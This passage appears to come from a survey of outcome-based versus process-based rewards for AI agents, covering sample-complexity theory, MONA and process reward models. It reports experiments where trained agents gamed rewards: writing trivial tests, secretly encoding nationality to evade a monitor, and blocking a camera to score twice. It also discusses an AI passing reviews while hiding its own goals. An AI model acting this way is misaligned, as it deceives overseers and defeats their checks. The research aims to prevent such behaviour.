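The coverage condition can hold even when the data rarely contain the best policy's whole trajectory. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two buttons, the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, and the data come from pressing buttons at random. The best policy presses the right button every time and random pressing does so half the time, so C(π) is 2. The best policy's whole trajectory appears only about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), but Jia and colleagues showed that the factor of 2 determines how much data the learner needs.

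The hard part of the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might overvalue one step by 0.3 and undervalue a later one by 0.3, and the total would still be right. They would then overestimate the total reward of a new policy that took only the first of these steps. But if many trajectories pass through the same state, the data combine different beginnings with different endings, so an error in only some of the beginnings shows up in the totals. Any errors that don't show up must cancel on nearly every route through the state, so they cancel for the new policy too.

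Ren and Xie (2026) later gave a more exact comparison in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They allow each step a reward of up to 1, so the total can reach H. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner with step labels needs on the order of H³/ε² trajectories, and one with only totals needs H⁴/ε². Outcome labels therefore require H times as many trajectories, or 30 times as many for a 30-step task. (If the total runs from 0 to 1, as before, the H⁴ becomes H², which is lower than the earlier H³.) No method can avoid the extra factor of H in general, because it is required even for some tasks with only two actions per step and no randomness in what follows an action.

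Both papers deal with data collected in advance, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning collects its own. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar polynomial bound for that case, again subject to a coverage condition. They also found that a learner that explores can't safely fit the step rewards first and choose a policy afterwards, because a bad early fit can keep it away from the data that would correct the fit. Their method therefore does both at once. They also showed that long trajectories aren't the only source of difficulty, by constructing a two-step task where outcome feedback needs exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the number of features that determine the reward grows.

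### Step rewards made from final scores

If a developer can run the agent onward from any point, final scores can themselves supply step rewards. Two natural candidates are the Q-function and the advantage. Q(s, a) is the average final reward after taking action a in state s and then carrying on with some reference policy. The advantage subtracts what the reference policy would earn from that state anyway:

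A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the reference policy's own choices.

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage of any reference policy can serve as a process reward. This follows from a known identity. If a new policy's steps are scored by the reference policy's advantage, the scores add up, on average, to the amount by which the new policy's final reward exceeds the reference's. Maximising the sum therefore maximises the final reward. Q lacks this property, and they constructed a task on which the policy with the highest total Q earns a final reward at least a third of a point lower than the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

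The returns desk gives a smaller example. Nine in ten orders are still returnable. Half the time, the reference policy skips the lookup and answers "yes", which is right 90% of the time. The other half of the time, it looks up the order but misreads the result so often that its answer is right only 50% of the time, although a correct reading would always give the right answer. Its overall success rate is 70%.

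| New policy | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the lookup, answer "yes" | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Look up the order, read carefully | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.0 |

The sum of Q favours guessing because it counts the chance of success again at every step, and so rewards routes on which the reference policy already does well. The advantages rank the two policies correctly, and their values, 0.2 and 0.3, equal the policies' gains over 0.7.

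The lookup still gets a negative score because the reference policy uses it poorly. Only the careful reading afterwards offsets this. The theorem guarantees that whole policies are ranked correctly, but a developer who read the step scores one at a time could easily conclude that lookups are a mistake.

### How far back a final score reaches

Emadi (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about long tasks in *The Critical Horizon*. The paper treats factory lines and AI reasoning as having the same problem of working out from the final inspection whether an early stage went wrong. Each later stage makes a good start harder to tell from a bad one.

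Let Δ² measure how far apart the good and bad cases are just after step t, and let η be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. (The measure is the χ²-divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.) After the remaining H − t steps, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² is left. Telling the two cases apart takes roughly one over this amount in samples, so with n samples the final result is informative only about steps within

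critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

of the end. Emadi applies the formula to a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. Then n × Δ² is 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.60.

| η | ln(1/η) | Critical horizon | Consequence for 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 7.60 ÷ 0.163 ≈ 47 steps | The first stages are out of reach, so the line needs a checkpoint |
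| 0.90 | 0.105 | 7.60 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 72 steps | Every stage is within reach of the final test |

The threshold depends heavily on η. In a simple model with two states, good and bad, η equals (1 − 2p)², where p is the chance that a step switches the state. The two values of η correspond to switching rates of about 3.9% and 2.6%. Few developers could say which rate describes their agent, and Emadi largely leaves estimating η from data to future work.

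Extra data helps a little. In the first case, about 17,000 wafers instead of 10,000 would bring all 50 stages within reach, but a 100-stage process would need 57 million by the same calculation. A checkpoint works better because it restarts the decay. With one inspection at the midpoint of the 50-stage process, no stage is more than 25 steps from the next check.

Emadi also argues that sampling more rollouts of the same task, as GRPO does, is a poor substitute. If W outcomes have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information as W ÷ (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 500 rollouts carry as much information as about five independent ones. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, ρ was about 0.49, so any number of rollouts would be equivalent to at most about two independent ones. The correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others.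 On any one problem, separate samples from the same model are independent, so taking more of them gives a better estimate of the model's success rate on that problem. The cap applies to learning lessons that must hold across tasks, where new tasks help more than further attempts at an old one.

### The assumption that separates the two results

The two papers are compatible. Jia and colleagues' bound is polynomial only while the coefficient C(π) stays moderate. According to Emadi, the coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps in long processes where any step may fail, so these processes don't meet that condition.

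Language agents may well be on the unfavourable side, because an agent's state is its whole context, including everything it has done so far. Jia and colleagues note that when the state contains the full text, covering states amounts to covering whole trajectories. In the button example, C(π) was 2 because the state was only the step number. If the state also records every earlier press, only about one attempt in 500,000 reaches the state that follows 19 correct presses, and C(π) rises to about a million. The task and the data are the same, but the learner can no longer treat different histories as one situation.

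It may do so only if the earlier choices no longer matter, but in many agent tasks they still matter. τ-bench, for instance, gives no credit for a nearly correct database. Ren and Xie studied this all-or-nothing case, with a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They proved that any method may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories for a task of H steps, even when each separate action is well covered. For 20 steps, no method is guaranteed to come within an eighth of the best policy with fewer than about 262,000 trajectories. Nearly all the trajectories are failures, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong.

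The papers also address different questions, since Jia and colleagues want a policy with a high final reward, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good. At the edge of the critical horizon with 10,000 samples, a good or bad step changes the success rate by at most about half a percentage point. It may be impossible to tell whether such a step was good or bad, but the difference also hardly matters for an agent that only has to succeed. All-or-nothing tasks are an exception. An early mistake in them is fatal, and its effect looks small only because the agent is still failing at the later steps too.

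In practice, developers start with a model that does better than random button presses. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step all-or-nothing task 36% of the time and a 64-step one about 4% of the time, so an outcome reward has some successes to reinforce. At 50% per step, it would essentially never finish either. This is one reason to fine-tune on demonstrations first. Starting with a capable model also probably explains why outcome rewards work better than the worst-case theorems would suggest. Emadi's test of the critical horizon used only synthetic chains, so the threshold for a real agent is unknown.

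### What the final score leaves out

All of this concerns how fast an agent can learn what the outcome reward measures. For Jia and colleagues, the recorded total is by definition the sum of the true step rewards:

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

R therefore already includes everything the developer cares about. They do mention that step feedback can correct an agent that makes mistakes on the way to a right answer. Their theorem doesn't cover such cases, because a mistake that loses reward would lower the total.

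The shop in the returns example wants answers that are correct and based on the order record. If its verifier checks only correctness, the labels leave out the second requirement, so an agent that always answers "yes" could score as well as one that checks the record imperfectly. Neither more trajectories nor a better algorithm can recover a requirement that the labels don't contain. Someone has to add it, either by looking at the steps or by changing the tasks so that guessing no longer scores well.

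How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A lucky guess about a returns window does little harm, and a customer who doubts the answer can ask again. An agent that sends payments, deletes files or emails suppliers may do damage long before any final check. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible action, about 6% of 64-step runs would include one. Some of those runs would still finish the task and earn full reward.

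An outcome reward also has to wait for consequences. This is tolerable during training, because developers can restore a container to its earlier state after a bad run, but they can't undo a sent email. A reviewer who judges a proposed step can object before the agent takes it. If a person reads each step of a deployed agent, that provides some protection whatever the training rewarded. When an agent runs unattended, how it acts at each step depends in large part on the habits it acquired in training. In the previous section, about two in five of one web agent's apparent successes failed the checks on evidence, which suggests that success alone is weak evidence of good habits.

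### Supervising process instead of outcomes

The best-known statement of the safety case is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) by Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a whole system to produce results that score well. At the other, they divide the task into parts that people understand and supervise each part directly. The second approach resembles the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of it to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

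Ought gives two reasons to reward an agent's steps rather than its outcomes. First, some tasks have no usable outcome data, because nobody can wait 30 years to find out whether a policy forecast deserved a reward. Second, any outcome measure is a stand-in for what people want, so a sufficiently capable system will eventually find it easier to raise the measure by corrupting it, for example by tampering with a sensor. Rewarding only the steps avoids this second problem because nothing in training depends on a measured outcome.

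In Ought's version of a literature review, separate components search for papers, check whether each study was a randomised trial, discard weak studies and combine the rest, and each component learns its own job. Giving one large model a score at every step falls short of this, because nobody knows how the model arrives at a step.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that each visible step is the outcome of a hidden process. If an AI thinks for five hours and then proposes to send an email, a reviewer who approves the email has supervised only the very short outcome of that thinking. Byrnes eventually settled on a narrower reading of process-based supervision from the AI safety writer Holden Karnofsky. The AI thinks without access to the outside world and proposes a step, which a reviewer sometimes judges before anyone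 carries it out. The score affects only the thinking that led to that proposal, so training never rewards an action in the world for having worked.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training rule and tested it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow:

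ordinary: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only through steps that looked sensible to the overseer beforehand. Earlier steps never get credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that when an agent trained this way chooses an action, it gains nothing from controlling later states or rewards.

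The rule targets what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. In their first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. The invented scores below illustrate the choice.

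| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals and favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step depends only on the first column, where the two are equal, so even a small approval for thoroughness is enough to favour thorough tests. In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests, for example by giving every case the same expected output. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code over ten runs of each method.

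The second experiment concerned loan applications. The applicant's nationality helped to predict how a simulated loan would perform, and a monitor looked for references to it in the agent's notes. Ordinary training taught the agent to encode nationality secretly in the first step and use it in the second, but MONA did not. In the third experiment, set in a small grid world, an agent could block a camera and then score twice for a task it should complete once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which analysed the released data, reports that the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of runs and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

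These settings are deliberately simple, and both experiments with language models had only two steps. They show that the mechanism works when the hack is known in advance, but they provide little evidence about whether it works for a 64-step agent whose worst hack nobody has thought of, which is the case MONA is meant for.

MONA also conflicts with the learning argument. Approval must not depend on what happened after the action, and Farquhar and colleagues say that this rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps. An advantage estimated from rollouts is the kind of score this excludes. In the table above, if the agent starts by writing each kind of test half the time, the average total is 1.8, so trivial tests have an advantage of +0.2 and thorough ones −0.2. Advantage is an excellent step reward when the final score is right, but here it would teach the hack faster because the final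 score is flawed.

### What approval in advance costs

An agent that learns only steps its overseer expects to work will not discover better ones. The usual example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

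Competition makes this disadvantage harder to accept. Ought concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single measure, and that computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. It argues that people will switch to process-based systems for the most important uses once outcome-trained systems cause visible trouble, if someone has developed the alternative by then. It adds that new norms or laws might also encourage the switch. Competition has so far had much the effect Ought feared, as reinforcement learning on verified final answers has become a standard part of training agents since 2022.

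A commenter on Ought's post raised a more practical doubt, that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it on specifying the outcome. This is sensible for the returns desk, where putting together a balanced set of orders takes less work than reviewing every lookup and removes the benefit of guessing. But specifying the outcome doesn't help with a 30-year forecast, or with damage that happens before the final check.

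Byrnes agrees that the method stops training from rewarding small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking until they grow into large ones, but expects it to limit very capable systems enormously, perhaps so much that they could do nothing significant. One reason is that a reviewer may lack the context to judge a step. If an AI designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel, a reviewer who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is an excellent question. The reviewer would also have to pick out the one useful step from thousands that look much like it, rather than accept any reasonable proposal, because the AI's reward depends only on the review. In the limit, this means redoing the project.

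The objection applies most directly to steps that gather information, which people who reward search or customer-service agents most want to encourage. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI says it is unsure about laser-safety rules and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The value of the purchase depends on whether the AI really is unsure, which the reviewer can't see. Training would favour purchases that look useful to a reviewer, whether or not they resolve the AI's uncertainty. Similarly, a returns agent could learn to open the policy page on every request and then ignore it.

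Byrnes limits the argument to systems that learn roughly as a brain does, by continual trial and error with a learned model of the world, and warns that it may not apply to language models. There are reasons to think that rewarding approval would limit their abilities less. Much of what a language agent knows about running a project comes from pretraining and imitation, so approval only has to steer planning it can already do. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model trained only on immediate rewards can still act coherently over long stretches, just as a model trained to predict the next token can write whole paragraphs. A judge model can also read much of the context that Byrnes's reviewer lacks in the language agent's trajectory, although it can't see what the agent worked out without writing down.

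### Overseers who cannot judge a step

Even a well-informed overseer can be wrong, and MONA does not protect against a single step that only looks good. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent that flatters its user in one reply gets its reward within that step, so MONA leaves the incentive in place. The agent also still gains by persuading the overseer that a step is useful. They suggest combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge better and, where the stakes justify it, putting substantial resources into deciding what to approve, for example through prediction markets or whole research projects.

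According to Byrnes, Karnofsky replies that proposing steps that look better than they are is a fault, but not the kind that leads to an AI out of human control. Byrnes largely accepts this, but worries that a capable AI may acquire goals of its own while learning to do well in reviews, which requires it to plan, notice what it doesn't know and predict how people will react. It could then pass every review until it had a chance to act on those goals. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely when training never rewards unintended results. Neither has an experiment that could settle the disagreement, which concerns systems more capable than any that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

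For present agents, the case for approving steps rather than judging results is stronger when the final check is late, partial or open to tampering. An overseer can judge a program more easily by whether it passes a thorough test suite than by each edit along the way, and a game of Go more easily by who won than by each move. But the result of a month's research or a reorganised set of accounts may be harder to assess than any one step that led to it, and easier to make look better than it is.

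It also needs an overseer that is practical to consult at every step, which usually means a trained model. Heath ran a small test of this by replacing MONA's exact approval in the camera task with a learned scorer. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The runs used at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do either. Because it rarely completed anything, it had few chances to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

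## How step scores are produced and how accurate they are

Approving steps in advance requires someone or something to judge each one. Developers have tried five sources of step scores, which differ in cost and in the kinds of mistakes they can detect.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | A written solution or trajectory | A label for each step | Expert time |
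| Repeated continuation | An unfinished attempt and a verifier | The share of continuations that succeed | Many extra runs |
| Two versions of one model | A trajectory | A number for each token | Little, if both versions are available |
| A judge model | A trajectory and written criteria | A critique and a score | Extra model calls |
| A program | The current state and a proposed move | A fixed score for the move | A solver for each kind of task |

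### Human labels

Process reward models started with school mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected step labels for solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They showed annotators a model's solution next to a reference solution and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After dropping about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

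The researchers trained a PRM on these labels to predict, after each step, whether everything so far was correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which needs no human labels because it predicts whether the final answer will be right. Each model then helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem.

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
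|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a great deal, but the human labels added little. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model produced the study's lowest rate of faulty reasoning, 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. The rate with the PRM was 3.8%, and the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is not meaningful in a sample of 200 problems.

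The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong reasoning can more easily lead to a right answer.

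A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on the harder MATH benchmark, using models built on GPT-4 and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and, in the main phase, stopped at the first negative one. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

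The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In smaller experiments, one label on a solution chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores:

score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

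Here pₜ is the PRM's probability that step t is correct. One step at 0.1 pulls the whole score below 0.1, as it should. But the product also favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77 and ten give 0.60.

When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model (PRM) chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test in which the large PRM, instead of people, labelled the training data for smaller models. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data, and the advantage grew as the data increased. This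 may explain why the much smaller DeepMind study found so little difference.

Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solver with it. Having people label each step, as they did, would take much more work for agent runs. A labeller can check a page of algebra in minutes, but a software run of 131,000 tokens is as long as a novel, and checking it may require knowing the whole code base.

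### Continuing from the same step

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labels with scores computed by sampling. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method, a model completes an unfinished solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the score of the latest step. A PRM trained on these scores can then predict them for new steps without the extra runs. *Math-Shepherd* reports that reinforcement learning with such a PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

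For the returns question, suppose the agent has just looked up the order. The developers save the attempt at that point and let the model finish it eight times. Six runs end in a correct answer, so the score is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. If four of eight runs started just before the lookup had succeeded, the lookup would appear to have added 0.25.

With only eight runs, the standard error of the 0.75 is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 8), or about 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.41 to 0.93. The standard error of the difference is about 0.23, so the apparent gain of 0.25 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error of a single score to 0.05 would take 75 continuations.

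Even with only eight continuations per step, scoring every step of a 64-turn run would take about 16,000 further turns, or some 250 times the length of the original run. *Stop Summation* (2025) also mentions the heavy computation, and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts.

More runs reduce the noise, but the score still measures how likely this particular model is to succeed from that step. A mistake that the model usually corrects can score well, and so can skipping the lookup and guessing "yes", since the verifier checks only the answer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) raises the related objection that such methods infer a step's quality only from the outcome. It proposes using symbolic checks to build faulty solutions in which the position of the first error is known.

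Running several continuations from the same step is harder with agents than with written solutions. A developer can copy a written solution and continue each copy separately, but an agent's actions also change things outside the text. Suppose the step being scored is issuing a refund, and the first continuation then closes the customer's case. Unless someone restores the database, the second continuation starts from a closed case and may fail for that reason. By the eighth run, the previous seven have changed the records, so six successes out of eight no longer describes the original step. Developers can often copy a simulated environment, but they can't copy a live website.

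### Scores from a model's own probabilities

Reinforcement learning itself leaves behind information about which steps are good. Training often rewards success while charging the model for drifting away from a reference version, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The charge is proportional to a number β. The policy that best balances the two has a known form:

trained probability = reference probability × exp(advantage ÷ β)

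Taking logarithms gives a score for any action a in any context s:

A(s, a) = β × log(π(a|s) ÷ π_ref(a|s))

where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference. Suppose that, on the returns question, training raised the probability of an order lookup from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered that of an immediate "yes" from 0.4 to 0.1. The lookup scores β × log 3, or +1.10β, and the guess scores β × log 0.25, or −1.39β.

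PRIME (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) uses this ratio to get token scores from outcome labels. It trains a scoring model so that the sum of the log-ratios over a whole answer predicts whether the answer is right, then rewards each token with its own log-ratio. No one has to label individual steps, but the scoring model also has to be trained.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that training by comparing two existing versions of a model. The method is meant for agents, whose irreversible actions often rule out repeated continuation. Earlier work had interpreted the log-ratio as a reward in settings where the next context depends only on what the model writes. That interpretation fails when a tool or a customer can reply in different ways, because a step's reward then also depends on how the expected value changes from one state to the next. Oh and colleagues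 proved that the log-ratio still equals the advantage, which averages over the possible replies. They call it the "progress advantage".

The proof assumes that training reached the best possible policy and that the reference model is the one used in training. Neither is easy to verify for a public model. The researchers had to pair released models with whichever earlier versions were available, and they concede that the optimality assumption is "barely falsifiable".

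In a controlled test, the researchers trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. This method picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points with an earlier base model in its place.

On real agent tasks, the score was still useful. Averaged over four benchmarks, choosing among eight attempts gave these success rates:

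| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma 4 (4B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best competing scorer | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The method outperformed a single attempt without random sampling on only two of the four benchmarks, online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two, it did no better and sometimes worse. The researchers also chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which makes the results look better, though they report that one fixed choice still beat the competing methods.

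Progress advantage did less well at predicting whether a retail customer-service attempt had succeeded. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. Progress advantage reached 0.66 to 0.72 for the four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, reached 0.85 to 0.90 for three of them and 0.66 for the fourth.

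Running two versions of a model over a finished trajectory takes little compute, but it requires access to both versions' probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for closed models. The ratio of those probabilities can only reflect what earlier training rewarded, so if that training rewarded lucky guesses, a lucky guess will get a high score.

### Judges that write a critique

A judge model can apply criteria that aren't built into any verifier, such as whether the agent used the right policy page. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng et al., 2026) trained a judge called Agent-RRM, which reads a whole trajectory without seeing the reference answer. It writes an analysis, then a critique of specific flaws, then one score from 0 to 1.

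The critique can point to a particular step, but the score covers the whole attempt. The score could therefore rank rollout C, which made a correct lookup but misread the date, above rollout D, which only repeated a search. But it couldn't show that C's lookup was right and its reading of the date was wrong.

To train the judge, the researchers collected trajectories from several models and had GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, write judgements of them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 28,000 of these and continued with reinforcement learning on about 90,000. Agent-RRM therefore learned what GPT-OSS-120B considers good work, including any mistakes it makes. They then trained an agent with

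reward = correctness of the answer + 0.3 × Agent-RRM's score

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, so high process scores can't outweigh correctness. In another version, the agent also reads the critique and tries again, and training uses both attempts.

| Training of the agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| With the judge's score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
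| With the score and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

GAIA tests general assistants, and the other two test web research. The agent received no critiques during these tests, so it had learned something lasting from the critiques in training, although the second attempts also gave it more training data. The score alone improved the GAIA result by about three questions. When the researchers varied the weight on two benchmarks, results were best between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5. These experiments show that the judge is useful for training, but they don't measure how often its scores are right.

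Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to check, so DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, uses a judge to grade them. The judge reads the whole proof, lists its faults and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A judge rewarded only for the right mark could give that mark while listing faults that don't exist, much as the essay judges described earlier reached correct verdicts through flawed critiques. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed faults were real.

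Unlike a proof, an agent's trajectory may not contain everything needed to judge it. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data analysis. An agent was supposed to draw a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. Its code ran without an error message and saved an image, and the agent reported success, but the zone was missing from the image. A PRM that saw only the text marked the step correct.

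The tested PRMs also made the opposite mistake. When an agent guessed a column name, got an error and learned from it how the file was organised, the PRMs often scored the attempt as a serious failure. Using one of them, ThinkPRM, to choose among 16 attempts raised the success rate from 32.67% to 40.00%, but taking the most common answer raised it more.

Qiu and colleagues built a judge, DataPRM, that can run its own code to inspect the files and intermediate results. It also has a separate label for mistakes the agent can correct. With 4 billion parameters and just over 7,000 training examples, it chose among attempts better than much larger models that only read the trajectory. Inspecting a file doesn't normally change it, so this method avoids most of the trouble with resetting an environment. But it requires access to the environment, and each check takes time.

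### Programs that check each move

If a program can solve the task, it can also score the agent's moves. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for three puzzles. A move the solver would choose earns +1, an illegal move earns −1, and most other legal moves earn 0.

In Sokoban, the solver looks for the shortest solutions and gives +1 to any move that starts one. In Sudoku, it gives +1 for correctly filling a cell whose number the rules already determine or, if there is no such cell, a cell with the fewest remaining options. A wrong number gets −1. In Minesweeper, it uses the visible board to calculate how likely each hidden cell is to contain a mine, then rewards safe moves or, if there are none, the least risky guess.

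The Minesweeper rule scores a move by what the player could have known. A reckless move that happens to miss a mine earns 0, and a sensible guess that hits one earns +1. An outcome reward would score the reckless move higher.

During training, the model proposes four moves in each position, and the algorithm compares each move's score with the average of the four. If three score 0 and one scores +1, the average is 0.25, so the good move is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. One of the top-scoring moves then determines the next position. The researchers compared this method with GRPO and with VinePPO, which scores a step by continuing from it several times.

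| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban solved | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO, three continuations per position | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Scores from the solver | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

VinePPO probably performed poorly because it judges a position by whether the model's continuations succeed. At a 5% success rate, all three continuations fail about 85% of the time, which makes a good position look the same as a hopeless one. The solver can identify a good move even if the model would never finish the puzzle. However, the methods used different amounts of computation, and the solver also steered training towards better positions.

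Label accuracy matters even with this much feedback. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels +1 and 0 for 20% of legal moves, the Sokoban success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, only slightly above GRPO. With 40% swapped, it was 16.8%, so success did not fall steadily as label noise increased.

A program that scores steps exactly can also miss important differences between them. In Sokoban, a harmless detour and a push that traps a box in a corner both earn 0, although the push loses the game.

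Most agent tasks have no solver. For customer service, Yuan and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to suggest good actions at each point and scored the agent by whether it matched them. On held-out tasks, success rose from 26.1% to 46.4% for airlines (compared with 34.8% for GRPO) and from 41.5% to 55.3% for retail (compared with 43.4%). But the accuracy of the scores depends on the quality of the suggestions, and a sensible action missing from them gets no credit. The researchers also did not test whether imitating the suggestions would have worked as well. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) proposes a more general alternative to puzzle solvers, in which a formal language provides checkable rewards for open-ended tasks.

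For the returns desk, a short program could check that the agent opened the current policy and used a real order number, but it couldn't easily test whether a question to the customer was worth asking.

### How often the scores are right

Testing a step scorer requires trajectories with reliable labels. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, produced 1,000 of them by having five models attempt 200 tasks. The tasks came from GAIA, BFCL, the τ-bench family and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. Human experts labelled all 8,509 of the agents' steps:

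- +1 for a correct step that advances the task
- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as harmless exploration or a valid link that turns out to be dead
- −1 for an incorrect or harmful step, including invented evidence and broken rules

After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something independent. The number of wrong steps therefore reflects how long mistakes last as well as how often agents make them.

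The labels show how much an outcome reward misses.

| Benchmark | Wrong steps in successful trajectories | Correct steps in failed trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 64.3% |

Rewarding only the final result would reinforce the bad steps in the middle column and discourage the good steps in the last one. The second error is more common in these figures. On BFCL, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed trajectories were correct.

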